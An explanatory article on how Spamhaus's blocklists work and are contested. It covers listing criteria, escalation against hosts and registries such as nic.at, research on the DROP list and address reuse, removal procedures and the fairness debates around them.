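A spammer who loses one address range can rent another under a new company name, so Spamhaus also compiled the Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO), which named the people and groups behind the spam along with their aliases and domains. A group qualified only if three internet providers had thrown it off for spamming or providing spam services. Keymer (2012), a network operator, cited this rule from Spamhaus' FAQ, but Word to the Wise's *ROKSO* (2013) gives the threshold as more than three networks.

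The rule may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. It requires three companies to have each given up a paying customer, but their decisions may not have been independent. CircleID's *Is Spamhaus Still Relevant* (2012) reported that major network providers acted on SBL listings. If a provider disconnected a customer because of an SBL listing, the resulting strike would be based on Spamhaus' own judgement, and all three strikes could come from the same investigation.

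It is also unclear how Spamhaus learned of terminations. After trying to find out how to report one, Keymer asked on NANOG's mailing list. Another member told him that Spamhaus did not take spam reports from people because it had its own spam traps. Those traps cannot show that a provider has closed an account.

A ROKSO record had wider effects than listing an address. Many internet providers and email services checked the register before accepting a customer, according to Word to the Wise. Major networks disconnected customers who were on it, according to CircleID's article. Networks associated with a group could appear on the register without having sent any mail. The bulk mailer e360 Insight was on the register before it sued Spamhaus in 2006.

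Spamhaus did not accept ordinary removal requests for ROKSO records. A group could ask for a review after six months without any spam traceable to it. Otherwise Spamhaus changed a record only when convinced that it had made a mistake. Word to the Wise says this happened, but not often, and that the burden of proof was fairly high. It adds that Spamhaus did a lot of research for each record and did not publish all of it, so a group might have to disprove evidence it had never seen.

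Spamhaus withdrew the register from public view at some point after 2023. It may have done so partly because publicly accusing named people carries legal risks that a list of addresses mostly avoids. A special version with evidence and logs is available to law enforcement. People on the register are now spared public accusation, but they can no longer read what Spamhaus has recorded about them.

### Declared listings

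The PBL is by far the largest of the lists. Spamhaus has reported that the list passed one billion addresses, nearly a quarter of all IPv4 addresses. It can grow so large because an internet provider only has to declare a range, and nobody needs to investigate anyone's conduct.

Spamhaus has to check whether the person making the declaration controls the addresses. It accepts no nominations from third parties. A provider must apply with a domain that appears in the public registration records for its range, and Spamhaus sends a confirmation code to the abuse mailbox at that domain. The provider then claims its ranges, and Spamhaus may take a day or two to verify them. After that, the provider can add and remove entries itself, and changes take effect within 15 minutes. If an owner has not declared a policy, Spamhaus applies its own until the owner does.

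The people using the addresses have no part in listing them. They usually notice a listing only when their mail bounces, often because their email program has stopped logging in to the provider's server. Turning the login back on would solve the problem, but the rejection notice tends to name Spamhaus without including this fix.

The provider using a range of addresses doesn't always control its PBL records. A provider that returns a range to the registry may forget to delete its PBL entries, and the next owner then has to ask Spamhaus for control. A small provider that rents its range from a larger network can't get an account for that range if the larger network has already claimed it, so the two have to settle the matter between themselves.

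### The dispute over secret criteria

Spamhaus publicly describes roughly what behaviour leads to an automated listing but withholds the precise triggers. It says bad actors would use the XBL's triggers to evade that list. Levine makes the same argument against publishing exact rules. Snowshoe spamming is good evidence for it, because spammers had already learned to send too little from each address to set off the filters, and exact limits would have made this easier.

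Secrecy also makes it hard to contest a listing. The CSS team doesn't share samples of the offending mail, so a sender can fix every fault it finds but can't show that there was no fault to begin with. Even Word to the Wise, which helps companies with these problems, said in 2012 that it did not know the specific criteria for the CSS. It added that no specific line separates responsible mailing from snowshoeing, though it is usually clear when someone is using an address range for snowshoeing.

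Receivers also have difficulty judging whether a blocklist is run appropriately. In the 2025 discussion with Levine, John Curran found this much harder than with internet routing, where the important records are open to inspection. A blocklist's entries may be visible, he wrote, but the information behind them is "far more opaque".

Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines, RFC 6471, advise operators to make their criteria for listing and delisting easily available and to respond quickly to removal requests, according to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012). Spamhaus complies if a general description of the behaviour counts as criteria. But the XBL and the CSS fall short if the criteria must be exact enough for an outsider to reach the same result from the same facts, and so would any automated list that followed Levine's advice.

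Levine's argument justifies keeping thresholds secret, but not withholding the evidence in a case from the listed party. The better reason for withholding that evidence is to protect spamtraps. A spammer can put a different code in every copy of a message, so even a sample without the recipient's address may reveal which trap received it. Spamhaus could disclose the date of the last detection and the general type of fault with much less risk. It already offers something similar for one common fault. A sender who suspects a misconfigured server can email a test address and immediately get a reply showing how the server identifies itself.

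A listed party also needs more explanation when an entry lasts longer or does more harm. An unexplained CSS entry that disappears after three days is a nuisance for most senders. SBL entries can last much longer, but Spamhaus publishes a record of the case. ROKSO contains the most serious accusations, yet since its withdrawal the people it names have had less access to the case against them than the owner of a single address on the SBL.

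## How listings put pressure on hosting companies and domain registries

When Spamhaus lists a spammer on the SBL, it notifies his hosting company, which earns money from him and can disconnect him. Spamhaus can't disconnect him itself, but it can make him costly to keep by listing more of the company's addresses, including some that belong to customers who have done nothing wrong. Widening a listing in this way is usually called escalation.

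### Escalation step by step

Egressif, in a guide to address reputation, quotes Spamhaus' policy on the subject. If a network "appears to Spamhaus to be a threat or hazard", Spamhaus may list its own infrastructure, wider ranges, the whole network or related networks. Triggers include ignoring notices for a significant period, letting removed spammers return repeatedly, and behaving like a bulletproof host. A case might develop as follows:

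1. A spammer rents a server at 192.0.2.99. Spamhaus lists that one address and emails the hosting company. Receivers start refusing the spammer's mail, and no other customer notices.
2. The company investigates, or doesn't. The spammer cannot resolve the matter without it, because Spamhaus accepts SBL removal requests only from the provider in charge of the address. In Spamhaus' example of how to deal with a spammer's dedicated account, the company disconnects the server, clears the customer's DNS entries and stops accepting mail for him.
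3. If the spam continues, perhaps from a neighbouring address, Spamhaus extends the listing to 192.0.2.0/24. Receivers now also refuse mail from other customers in that range. This is collateral blocking, the blocking of innocent users who share or inherit a correctly listed address or range.
4. If the company still does nothing, Spamhaus can list the company's own mail servers. Its invoices and replies to customers start to bounce.
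5. The company compares what the spammer pays with what the listings cost. It either removes him and asks for the listings to end, or keeps him and accepts the losses.

The third step puts pressure on the company by harming its other customers, who may complain or leave. Spamhaus says it escalates rarely and only as a last resort. The threat works best on companies with many legitimate customers. Bulletproof hosts have few such customers to lose, and one of these hosts, CyberBunker, retaliated in 2013.

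A company that ignores abuse notices through carelessness can look much like one that is complicit. Spamhaus therefore advises networks to publish an abuse address and have someone with the authority to fix problems check it often.

Spamhaus' grounds for an SBL listing also include "spam services", which support spam or malware operations. These include bulletproof hosting, whether the company provides "DNS, web, mail or other services". Because the policy covers DNS, it applies to those who keep domain names working as well as to hosting companies.

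Some companies act before any escalation. In *Request Spamhaus contact*, Lyon (2011) told NANOG's mailing list that his hosting company, Black Lotus, had cut off two customer ranges that Spamhaus had listed for hosting websites advertised in drug spam. Spamhaus had listed one of them less than ten hours earlier. In another exchange on the list, Lyon said an emailed complaint had to go through "due process" at his company, but a Spamhaus listing was "sufficient". Another member replied that such a policy was designed only to keep the company off blocklists.

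Black Lotus discarded all traffic to the two ranges, whereas a mail server using a blocklist only refuses messages. Nobody could reach the websites hosted there, including people whose mail providers had never used Spamhaus. Spamhaus says it blocks nobody, but Black Lotus treated its decision as sufficient reason to cut customers off and did not examine the evidence itself.

### The Austrian registry, 2007

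A registry keeps the database of all domains under an ending such as .at, and registrars sell those domains to the public. In the spring of 2007 a gang called Rock Phish was using .at domains for phishing, luring people to fake bank pages to steal their passwords. According to The Register's *Austrian domain registrar 'aids' phishers* (2007), the gang had favoured Hong Kong's .hk domains until the company running them began cleaning up. Phishing researcher Gary Warner counted 69 .at domains the gang had used since 17 April.

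Spamhaus asked the Austrian registry, nic.at, to suspend the domains. Wein's *„Phishing Domains“ and nic.at*, which presents the registry's side, reports that Spamhaus threatened action that could harm the registry's connectivity. The registry refused, arguing that the names themselves were harmless, that the fraud lay in the content of the websites, and that hackers might have taken over innocent people's sites. It offered to withdraw a domain if somebody proved that the holder's registration details were false.

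On 13 June Spamhaus listed 192.174.68.0/24, a range of addresses belonging to the registry nic.at. *Richtlinien gegen Phishing-Domains* (Weimer, 2007) reproduces the SBL record, which accused the registry of "knowingly providing services to spammers (mainly phishers)". The record named six domains that were still active, the oldest after eight weeks. Spamhaus representatives had gone to Vienna to discuss the problem, without success. They considered the demand for proof unacceptable while the fraud continued.

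Wein says that most of nic.at's email to domain holders, registrars and others then failed. According to an Austrian reader's timeline published in *Blocklists & Politics* (Carothers, 2007), nic.at moved to new addresses and Spamhaus listed those within hours. A British lawyer acting for nic.at demanded that Spamhaus remove the entries. The blocking ended by 21 June, leaving a symbolic entry for an address no machine used.

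Spamhaus and nic.at disagree about why the listing ended. In the timeline, nic.at maintains that it removed no domains and that the companies hosting the sites finally acted. Spamhaus' *Ongoing abuse problems at Nic.at and DENIC* (2015) says that nic.at reported the domains suspended on the day of the listing, which is hard to reconcile with a block lasting about a week. At the time, Spamhaus' head, Steve Linford, told The Register that many of the domains had been suspended but that users reported some still live at nic.at. He credited other registrars and hosting providers with taking down those websites. The pressure may have hastened the suspensions and takedowns, but the accounts do not establish that nic.at gave in.

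They also disagree about whether nic.at was free to act. Wein cited Austrian Supreme Court rulings that the registry is not responsible for the content of websites. Such rulings do not require nic.at to suspend domains, but they do not forbid it either. The stronger obstacle was nic.at's contract with domain holders, which did not allow it to cancel a domain because of a website's content. Its general counsel wrote in a later letter that the registry would face "full liability" to the holder if it did so without a court order.

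*Enlisting registrars in fighting phishing and other scams* (WBrown, 2007) quotes Spamhaus' answer that nic.at should have terms forbidding criminal use. This was a reasonable long-term demand. Russia's .ru registry adopted terms in 2011 that let registrars suspend phishing domains at the request of organisations it had designated as competent. But nic.at could hardly rewrite its contracts within days, and Spamhaus was asking it to break them on the word of a private foreign organisation.

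The longer-term effects were modest. According to *Communiqué über die Sitzung des Domainbeirates am 04.10.2007* (Schmidbauer, 2007), nic.at and its advisory council agreed that the registry would pass reports to the registrar and contact the holder where this seemed useful. It still would not suspend a domain whose name was unobjectionable. Spamhaus complained again in 2015, when it published about 40 .at domains that criminals had used to run networks of infected computers and said nic.at had made no essential changes to its policies.

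Austria's association of internet providers had meanwhile warned its members about Spamhaus' "overreaction". On a RIPE mailing list (2013), where European network operators discuss policy, Wilfried Woeber wrote that Spamhaus had lost credibility with him by knowingly disregarding local law in the affair. Another member replied that the phishers had disregarded the law too.

### Google Docs, 2010

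Google was a different problem because few receivers could realistically refuse its mail. On 19 August 2010, Softpedia (2010) reported that Spamhaus had listed addresses used by Gmail. It corrected the story a day later to say that the target was Google Docs, where spammers were posting pages and advertising them by email. The security blog Sucuri found that the SBL entry, which covered 74.125.227.0/24, connected the range with "Canadian Pharmacy", a spam operation on ROKSO.

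The listed range included the addresses of Gmail's website but not the servers that sent its users' mail. The listing could still block messages, because some filters also check the addresses behind the links in a message. Spam Resource's *Blogger listed on Spamhaus blacklist* (2007) had described the same effect when Spamhaus listed Google's blogging service, where an innocent person's message could bounce because it linked to his blog.

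Spamhaus defended such listings as "pointers to the abused resource", which it used when Google was too slow to remove malicious pages. Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus and Gmail* (2010) agreed that Google did too little to police its users and said the listing was not exactly a false positive (a listing of a party that did not meet the list's criteria). A contributor to the NANOG mailing list (2011) objected that the SBL was supposed to contain only verified spam sources. Google had told Computerworld, apparently during an earlier episode, that it disabled accounts that broke its rules and was already working to limit the Docs problem.

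Google cleaned up quickly, and Spamhaus removed the listing. Spamhaus blocked ordinary mail from the Austrian registry nic.at but not from Gmail. A receiver that suddenly lost all mail from Gmail would probably stop using the list, whereas few would notice missing mail from an Austrian registry. Spamhaus's power over a company therefore depends partly on whether receivers can do without that company's mail. Spamhaus has since used informational listings, which block nothing, to notify Google and other free providers of serious abuse.

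### Refusing all traffic

DROP (Don't Route Or Peer) is a tiny subset of the SBL that Spamhaus describes as an advisory "drop all traffic" list. A network that follows the advice exchanges no traffic with the listed ranges. Roller Network, for example, announces such a ban for its whole network in *Spamhaus Don't Route Or Peer (DROP) List*. Operators can also check a prospective customer's addresses against DROP before agreeing to carry their traffic.

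The list is free for everyone, and Spamhaus particularly encourages its use by backbone networks, which carry traffic for other networks. If a backbone blocks a range of addresses, the block also applies to all the networks that depend on it, and most of their users will never have heard of DROP. However, Li and colleagues found signs of the list's use in only a small share of the American networks they tested.

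DROP originally excluded any IP address range that a legitimate network had passed on to a customer, even if the customer was a confirmed spammer. A separate list, EDROP, covered such ranges if professional spammers or cybercriminals controlled them. Spamhaus merged the two lists in April 2024, although its FAQ still states the old exclusion. Ranges that a legitimate hosting company rents out may now appear on the main list, so the company has more reason to check who is renting them.

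ASN-DROP applies the same advice to entire networks, which it lists by autonomous system number (ASN). Spamhaus says a listed network must be hijacked or leased by professional criminals and "send no legitimate traffic". By that standard, one honest customer should be enough to keep a network off the list.

Others apply the idea more loosely. *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You*, from the consulting firm Interisle, combined the firm's cybercrime data with public lists, with help from AI, to suggest networks that readers might block. In one case, the author found alarming numbers of abuse reports but no confirmation that the network was a bulletproof host, and left the decision to the reader.

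### What happened to 712 listed ranges

Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues (2022), in *Stop, DROP, and ROA*, followed all 712 address ranges that Spamhaus added to DROP between June 2019 and March 2022. For the 526 ranges with available Spamhaus case records, they used the records to identify the type of abuse. They then compared daily copies of the list with archives of the ranges that networks had announced to one another as reachable. They set aside 45 ranges from two alleged frauds in Africa because those ranges made up almost half of the listed address space and would have distorted the results.

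Within 30 days of listing, 19% of the ranges had disappeared from internet routing. The proportion depended heavily on how the abuser had obtained the addresses:

- Of the hijacked ranges, which somebody had taken by fraud or announced without the owner's permission, 70.7% disappeared.
- Of the ranges that no registry had allocated to anyone, 54.8% disappeared.
- Ranges that their abusers held legitimately, such as those of bulletproof hosts, mostly stayed.

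A hijacker can abandon stolen addresses once they lose their value and take others, but a bulletproof host has paid for its addresses and so has more reason to stay. Oliver and colleagues say they cannot prove that the listings caused the withdrawals. They had no comparison group of similar hijacked ranges that Spamhaus had not listed, and some hijackers would presumably have moved on anyway.

Few networks seem to have enforced the list directly. Among the networks that supplied complete routing data, three appeared to filter out DROP's ranges, and one confirmed it. The address registries may have had more effect. They had taken back 17.4% of the malicious-hosting ranges by the end of the study, though the researchers do not show that DROP was the reason.

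Some owners recovered their address ranges and secured them. An owner can publish a digitally signed statement of which network may announce a range, so that other networks can reject announcements from anyone else. Among ranges that had no such statement when Spamhaus listed them, owners signed 42.5% of those that later left DROP and 13.8% of those that stayed on it. The rate for ranges never on DROP was 22.3%. To get off the list, owners had to show that the problem would not recur, which probably encouraged them to sign.

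The hijackers also made their use of the addresses look legitimate. Many networks check public routing registries to see who may announce a range, but the largest registry did not verify its entries. Hijackers had registered themselves there for 57 of the ranges, in all but two cases less than a week before they started using the addresses.

In another case, a Peruvian network stopped using an address range in July 2020 but left its signed statement in place. That December, hijackers announced the range through a Russian network and falsely gave the Peruvian network's number as the origin, so the announcement passed the check. The researchers found six more ranges with the same pattern, only three of which were on DROP. Blocklist investigators evidently catch some, but not all, of the fraud that automated checks accept.

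### From a blocklist entry to a suspended domain

Suspending a domain makes it stop working for everyone, whichever blocklists their providers use. This is appropriate if a criminal registered the domain for fraud. If somebody has hacked an honest owner's website, suspension harms the owner and may be the wrong response even if the blocklist entry is correct. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, written for the European Commission, estimated that about 25% of the phishing domains on blocklists, and 41% of those distributing malware, belonged to legitimate users whose sites had been compromised. They recommend that the hosting company remove the harmful pages in such cases.

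On 5 April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, strengthened its contracts with registrars and with the registries that run generic top-level domains such as .com. A registrar with "actionable evidence" that a domain is being used for DNS abuse must now promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry must either refer the case to the registrar or act itself.

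The contracts require companies to consider the cause and severity of the harm and the possible collateral damage, so suspension is not always required, and notifying the owner of a hacked website may be enough. The contracts also do not make a blocklist entry actionable evidence in itself. They define DNS abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these, so a domain that only advertises a shop through spam can qualify for a blocklist without triggering the duty to act. The contracts do not cover country registries such as nic.at.

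In 2026 Interisle and the i2Coalition, a trade association of domain and internet infrastructure companies, disagreed publicly about what blocklists prove. Interisle had reported that 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025 were already listed as malicious on blocklists or similar security feeds. It projected the true figure at about 20%, or 16.8 million domains. Besides the count of listed domains, the 20% figure depends on assumptions about future listings and about which domains belong together.

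Greg Aaron, a partner at Interisle, responded to criticism from the association's executive director, Christian Dawson. By Aaron's account, Dawson argued that blocklists overstate abuse, and that adding more of them raises the number of domains counted without giving a more accurate count of those that warrant action. Dawson also objected to counting domains that were listed only as spam, were unclassified, or were used in ways outside ICANN's definition of abuse. He understood Interisle to mean that registrars should automatically suspend any listed domain.

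Aaron denies the last point and says registrars should act on evidence they are comfortable with. He responds to the others by arguing that blocklists understate abuse because each detects only part of it, and that domains marked as spam often lead to phishing or malware. He also points out that many of the association's members use the same lists to protect their own customers, and that some sell lists.

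That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can sensibly use a list to refuse a message, which the sender can send again by other means, and still want better evidence before it takes down somebody's website. The small overlap between lists may mean that each list finds real abuse that the others miss, as Aaron believes, or that they apply different standards and make different mistakes. To find out which, somebody would have to investigate a random sample of the domains that appear on only one list.

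Aaron's stronger point is that Interisle tried to leave out hacked websites. He says criminals registered 85 to 90% of listed phishing domains themselves, compared with about 75% in the European study. Even by his figures, a registrar that suspended every listed phishing domain would be wrong in 10 to 15% of cases. Spamhaus' DBL could reduce these errors because it uses separate return codes for legitimate domains that have been abused.

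Aaron also cites FUNNULL, a company under American sanctions that supplies infrastructure to investment scammers and registered perhaps a million domains in 2025. A scam site that neither steals passwords nor installs malware can fall outside ICANN's definition, however obvious the fraud. Registrars may suspend such domains under their own terms, but ICANN's rules do not require it. Aaron would prefer that registrars refuse suspicious bulk registrations, since criminals replace suspended domains faster than anyone can report them.

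A registrar can also ask for evidence that its own staff can check. Interisle's *Reporting Domain Abuse* describes a complaint to the registrar Gname about gov-nty.cc, a phishing site. Gname insisted that the complainant use its online form, and the complainant submitted it with a screenshot of the page. Gname then suspended the domain.

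## How a listing is removed

Pressure on a hosting company works only if the company can end it by dealing with the abuse. Spamhaus therefore provides a way off each of its address lists. Mail server operators can remove their addresses from the CSS, XBL and PBL through a web page called the IP and Domain Reputation Checker. For the SBL, the responsible network has to ask Spamhaus for removal. The table gives Spamhaus' current rules.

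| List | Who may ask | What they must show | How long it takes | After a relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | Whoever is responsible for the address | Nothing at first, though Spamhaus tells them to fix the cause | Fast on request; otherwise the entry normally expires three days after the last detection | Immediate re-listing |
| XBL | Anyone with a listed address, through the checker | That they have dealt with the infection or security fault | No published time; the entry expires at some point after the activity stops | The software can list the address again |
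| PBL | The person or company holding a fixed address, if the network's policy allows it; the network itself for whole ranges | That the address belongs to a properly configured mail server | About 15 minutes | Spamhaus reverses the removal as soon as it detects spam |
| SBL | Only the internet provider or hosting company in charge of the address | That the abuse has ended, and how | No published time and no automatic expiry | A new listing, or escalation if a supposedly removed spammer keeps coming back |

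### Expiry and self-service

Spamhaus describes CSS removals as "no-questions-asked", within limits that it doesn't specify. It can do this because a wrong removal does little harm. If the address is still sending spam, the software will detect it and restore the entry.

Someone who keeps removing an address without fixing the underlying problem will lose access to automatic removal. Miller (2022), in *View, request and manage IP & Domain removals from the Customer Portal*, a guide for paying customers of Spamhaus Technology, explains that after frequent re-listings, the next request opens a ticket instead. The removals team then discusses the problem with the requester before removing the address again. Miller adds that an address on the SBL must come off that list before anyone can request its removal from the others.

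To remove an address from the PBL, the applicant must instead prove that the address is suitable for a mail server. It must be permanently assigned to the applicant, its name in the DNS must be set up correctly, and no other machine behind it may send mail directly. Spamhaus rejects requests from free email accounts such as Gmail because it expects a mail server's administrator to have an email address at a matching domain. The network's owner can also forbid customers to remove their addresses, according to Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)*.

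A removal from the PBL expires after a year, or sooner if the network's owner sets a shorter period. This may explain a complaint in *Spamhaus PBL on static IP* (2021), a thread on the forum of the British provider Plusnet. A customer who ran a mail server on a fixed address found the address back on the list "every six months or so".

### Who can ask for an SBL removal

Spamhaus says that only the network or hosting company can deal with an SBL removal, "due to the technical nature of these listings". Plenty of customers are technically competent, so a better explanation is that the company controls the address and can check whether the spammer has gone. The company also risks escalation if it keeps vouching for spammers who come back, whereas a spammer writing on his own behalf could promise anything.

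A customer with a listed address therefore has to persuade both his provider and Spamhaus that the problem is over. He reads the SBL record, fixes the problem permanently and explains the solution to his provider's abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints about the network. If they agree, they email the SBL team. Spamhaus always wants to know how the customer or provider solved the problem, and it alone decides whether to remove the entry. If the customer was a spammer with his own server, Spamhaus also suggests that the provider reset the name attached to the address and remove his details from the public registration records.

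Palisade's *Email blocklist · The Spamhaus Project*, a vendor's summary, says there is no fixed processing time. Shnaider, in *How to Remove Your IP from the Spamhaus SBL (2026)*, a guide from the email company Warmy, says the SBL team acts promptly once it confirms the problem is over, but gives no figures. The provider may well cause more of the delay, since its abuse desk has other complaints to read and little to gain from helping one small customer.

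### A small firm inherits a spammer's address

Suppose a firm with ten employees rents a server to run its own email. The hosting company gives it the address 192.0.2.99, which is still on the SBL because the previous customer used it for spam. The address is also on the PBL, because the hosting company assumed its customers would only run websites and listed the whole range.

1. The firm sends its first invoice, and it bounces. The rejection notice names Spamhaus and, as Spamhaus (2024) explains for SBL listings, includes a link to the details. Spamhaus did send an email about the listing, but it went to the hosting company before the firm became a customer.
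2. The firm opens the SBL record and finds that the spam dates from before its contract. It checks its own server anyway, because a new infection would give Spamhaus a reason to keep the entry.
3. The firm can't apply to Spamhaus itself. It sends the hosting company's abuse desk the number of the SBL record, the date on which it took over the address and the result of its check.
4. The abuse desk confirms that the previous customer has left, clears his remaining DNS entries and explains this to the SBL team. If he has merely moved to a neighbouring address at the same company, Spamhaus has good reason to refuse.
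5. Spamhaus removes the entry. The change reaches its servers within minutes, though a receiver's resolver may keep the old answer a little longer.
6. The invoice bounces again, this time because of the PBL. The firm gives its server a proper name in the DNS and requests removal through the checker, using an email address at its own domain. About 15 minutes later the address is off the list. If the hosting company's policy forbids such removals, the firm has to go back to the abuse desk.
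7. The firm sends the invoice a third time, and it arrives. It also has to resend everything else that bounced in the meantime.

If the hosting company is attentive, the whole process might take a day. If its abuse desk doesn't respond, the firm has no other published route to an SBL removal. It will probably ask for a different address, move to another hosting company or pay a commercial relay to send its mail. Spamhaus suggests using a relay to people whose addresses are unsuitable for a mail server.

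An inherited CSS entry is less trouble because it often expires before the next customer finishes setting up. The PBL's removal rules may once have been stricter for new tenants than they are now. In *Spamhaus PBL*, another Plusnet thread, a customer posted a notice from the removal system warning that an automatic check would restore the entry if the address had "any history of sending spam". Under that rule, the previous tenant's spam could have counted against the new one. Under its current rules, Spamhaus reverses a removal only if it later detects spam from the address.

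### Complaints, and why Spamhaus won't bargain

People who know the procedure tend to find it workable. Michael Rathbun, who helps what he calls honest senders get their mail delivered, wrote in the August 2025 NANOG discussion that Spamhaus occasionally lists his clients even when every recipient has confirmed a subscription, but that it is normally "quite responsive" in resolving such cases.

Other senders resent Spamhaus. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* mentions dozens of critical reviews on Trustpilot. One reviewer claimed that Spamhaus had "destroyed the work I've done over the past eight years" and discredited 30 of his domains. Such reviews don't establish whether the listings were wrong, since spammers can post them too.

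Lyon, of the hosting company Black Lotus, made more specific complaints on NANOG's mailing list in January 2011. He said Spamhaus had blocked a range of 2,048 addresses and expected him to search his customer database for people on the ROKSO register. He didn't have the resources for that, he said, but would act if Spamhaus told him exactly what was wrong. In a second message, he wrote that his abuse desk had received its first Spamhaus notice three days earlier, and that he had already passed it to the customer. He thought Spamhaus could have waited, since the websites had been online for months, though his own company had not noticed them in that time.

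Somebody from Spamhaus contacted Lyon later that day, and they agreed on what each side would do. By then he had taken the dispute to a large audience of network operators, which few small senders could do. In *SPAMHAUS SBL team contacts*, Afshari (2019) asked a European mailing list how to reach the SBL team other than through its published address, because he needed to speak to them urgently. He was told that the published address was the best way.

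Spamhaus also tells senders that no consultant has special privileges to influence or speed up a removal. If insiders could obtain exceptions, people would soon sell access to those insiders, and spammers would have the most reason to buy it. Automated entries leave little to negotiate, because an entry will expire if the traffic has stopped, and otherwise the software will list the address again. This reasoning is less convincing for the SBL, where an entry can depend on an investigator's opinion that a company tolerates spammers. A company can reasonably dispute that opinion even when it has nothing to fix.

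### Notice, reasons, an answer and a second reviewer

Lawyers commonly expect a fair procedure to give people notice of a pending decision, reasons for it, a chance to respond and a review by someone other than the first decision-maker. Spamhaus is a private organisation and doesn't have to meet these standards as a court would, but they are still a useful test because a listing can stop a company's mail across much of the internet.

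Spamhaus notifies only networks, so the customer using the address usually learns of a listing from a bounced message. Listing an address without warning the customer is defensible when waiting would let a spammer finish a mailing. Spamhaus often can't notify the customer because only the hosting company may know who that is, so much of the blame for late notice lies with companies that don't forward Spamhaus's emails.

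Spamhaus explains SBL listings well through public case records, and a network can see all of its entries on one page. It explains CSS listings poorly, though it may give a listed party some further information if the machine seems to have been hacked.

A sender can contest a listing only after it has taken effect. This matters less on the CSS, because he can usually get the address removed without arguing. On the SBL he must rely on his provider to make his case, and the provider may find it cheaper to drop him than to defend him. The procedure is also designed for people who have fixed something. In Miller's walk-through, the requester has to describe what was done to fix the problem, which is difficult for someone who did nothing wrong.

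Independent review is the weakest part of the removal process. In its published SBL procedure, Spamhaus doesn't promise that anyone other than the investigator who made an entry will consider a request to remove it. Shnaider says a sender can take a disputed listing to a "European Review Team", but Spamhaus doesn't mention this team in its SBL removal instructions, and the team would be part of Spamhaus anyway. The automated lists offer better review, because a person checks the software's decision when a sender opens a ticket. The only review outside Spamhaus is through the courts, which are slow and expensive.

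Senders may have a harder time with a mailbox provider's own filter. Issa Diao, co-founder of the payment platform OutVoice, told IBM that the share of subscribers who opened his company's newsletter had fallen from around 80% to 10% after it began landing in spam folders. As far as he knew, he could only try "filling out a Google form and literally just screaming into the void".

### Paying to get off a list

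Spamhaus never charges for removal and warns that any offer to arrange it for a fee is a scam. UCEPROTECT, a Swiss blocklist operator, charges 89 to 449 Swiss francs (about $110 to $557) per address for quick removal, according to IBM.

In RFC 6471, Lewis and Sergeant say that the operator of a list that implies wrongdoing must not demand fees or donations for delisting or for faster handling, and they recommend that receivers avoid any list whose operator does. They are concerned that such charges look like extortion and damage the reputation of blocklists in general. They do not object to charging receivers for using a list.

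The distinction between charging receivers and charging for removal is sound because the two fees reward different behaviour. An operator paid by receivers loses business if those receivers notice too many mistakes, while one that sells removals can earn money from every entry, including the wrong ones, and has a reason to make the free route slow. A wrongly listed company that can't wait would still be paying to correct the operator's error, even though the operator could argue that urgent requests take staff time and that nobody has to pay.

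Spamhaus Technology comes slightly closer to charging for removals than the Project does. Its paying customers can request removals through a portal that shows all their tickets together and doesn't make them confirm their email address each time. Miller promotes the portal as a convenience and doesn't claim that these customers' requests get priority. If the requests did get priority, the company would in effect be charging for faster handling.

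IBM reports that few major mailbox providers are thought to use UCEPROTECT, so many senders could probably ignore a listing there. A sender who doesn't know this may pay for removal anyway.

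## How often blocklists are wrong, and who pays for it

Removal requests correct individual blocklist entries, but they don't show how many entries are wrong, because some wrongly listed parties never ask to be removed and some spammers do. Researchers have tried to measure the errors directly, with more success for some kinds of error than for others.

### Coverage, false positives, collateral blocking and delay

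A list can leave abusers off, accuse the wrong party, block bystanders or be out of date. Each failure needs its own measure.

- Coverage is the share of abusive sources that a list contains: abusive sources on the list ÷ all abusive sources.
- A false positive is a listing that the list's own criteria don't justify. The rate can mean wrong entries ÷ all entries, or innocent parties on the list ÷ all innocent parties.
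- The amount of collateral blocking, in user-days, is the number of innocent users affected × the days they spend blocked.
- Delay is the time from the start of the abuse to the listing, or from the end of the abuse to the removal.

The two false-positive rates can differ greatly. Suppose that 100,000 addresses send no spam, and that a list of 1,000 entries includes 50 of them by mistake. Then 5% of the entries are wrong, but only 0.05% of the innocent addresses are listed. The operator can correctly advertise the second figure, and a critic can correctly quote the first. NBER's *Quantitative Evaluation of DNSBLs*, a comparison that the American economics research organisation made for its own mail server, advises readers to take claims of very low false-positive rates "with a grain of salt".

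Whether an entry is wrong also depends on the list. A home connection is correctly listed on the PBL even if its owner has never sent spam. When a receiver mistakes an error code for a listing, the list isn't wrong either.

Researchers can't calculate a blocklist's coverage or false positives exactly, because no study has a complete record of who is abusive. Whether a message is spam depends on whether the recipient agreed to get it, which outsiders usually can't see. Abusers also hide, addresses change hands, and each network operator sees only its own traffic. Researchers therefore measure something narrower that they can verify.

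### Shared and reassigned addresses

IPv4 addresses are scarce, so internet providers often put several customers behind one address, a technique called network address translation (NAT). They also reassign addresses over time.

*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) looked for both situations on 151 free IPv4 blocklists, which listed 2.2 million addresses over 83 days in 2019 and 2020.

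To detect shared addresses, the researchers used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs answer test messages from strangers. Their crawler asked BitTorrent users for the addresses and port numbers of other users. Port numbers distinguish connections at the same address. When an address appeared with several ports, the crawler sent a message to each. If replies came from different ports with different user identifiers, at least two people were using the address at once. If only one port replied, one person had probably just changed ports.

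The crawler found 48.7 million addresses. About 2 million were shared, and 29,700 of those were on a blocklist. Of the blocklisted shared addresses, 68.5% had only two detectable users, 2.2% had ten or more, and one had 78. The real numbers must be higher, because the crawler could count only people who were using BitTorrent at that moment.

To find reassigned addresses, Ramanathan and colleagues used RIPE Atlas, whose volunteers connect small measuring devices to their home or office networks. Its logs record each device's address over time. Of 15,703 devices, 629 got a new address about once a day. The researchers assumed that the provider was reassigning all 256 addresses in the same range as each of these devices, and they counted 22,700 blocklisted addresses in those ranges. This overcounts wherever a provider reassigns only part of a range.

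Shared addresses appeared on 60% of the lists and reassigned addresses on 53%. Each group made up little more than 1% of all listed addresses, but the methods for detecting them miss most networks, so the true shares are probably much larger.

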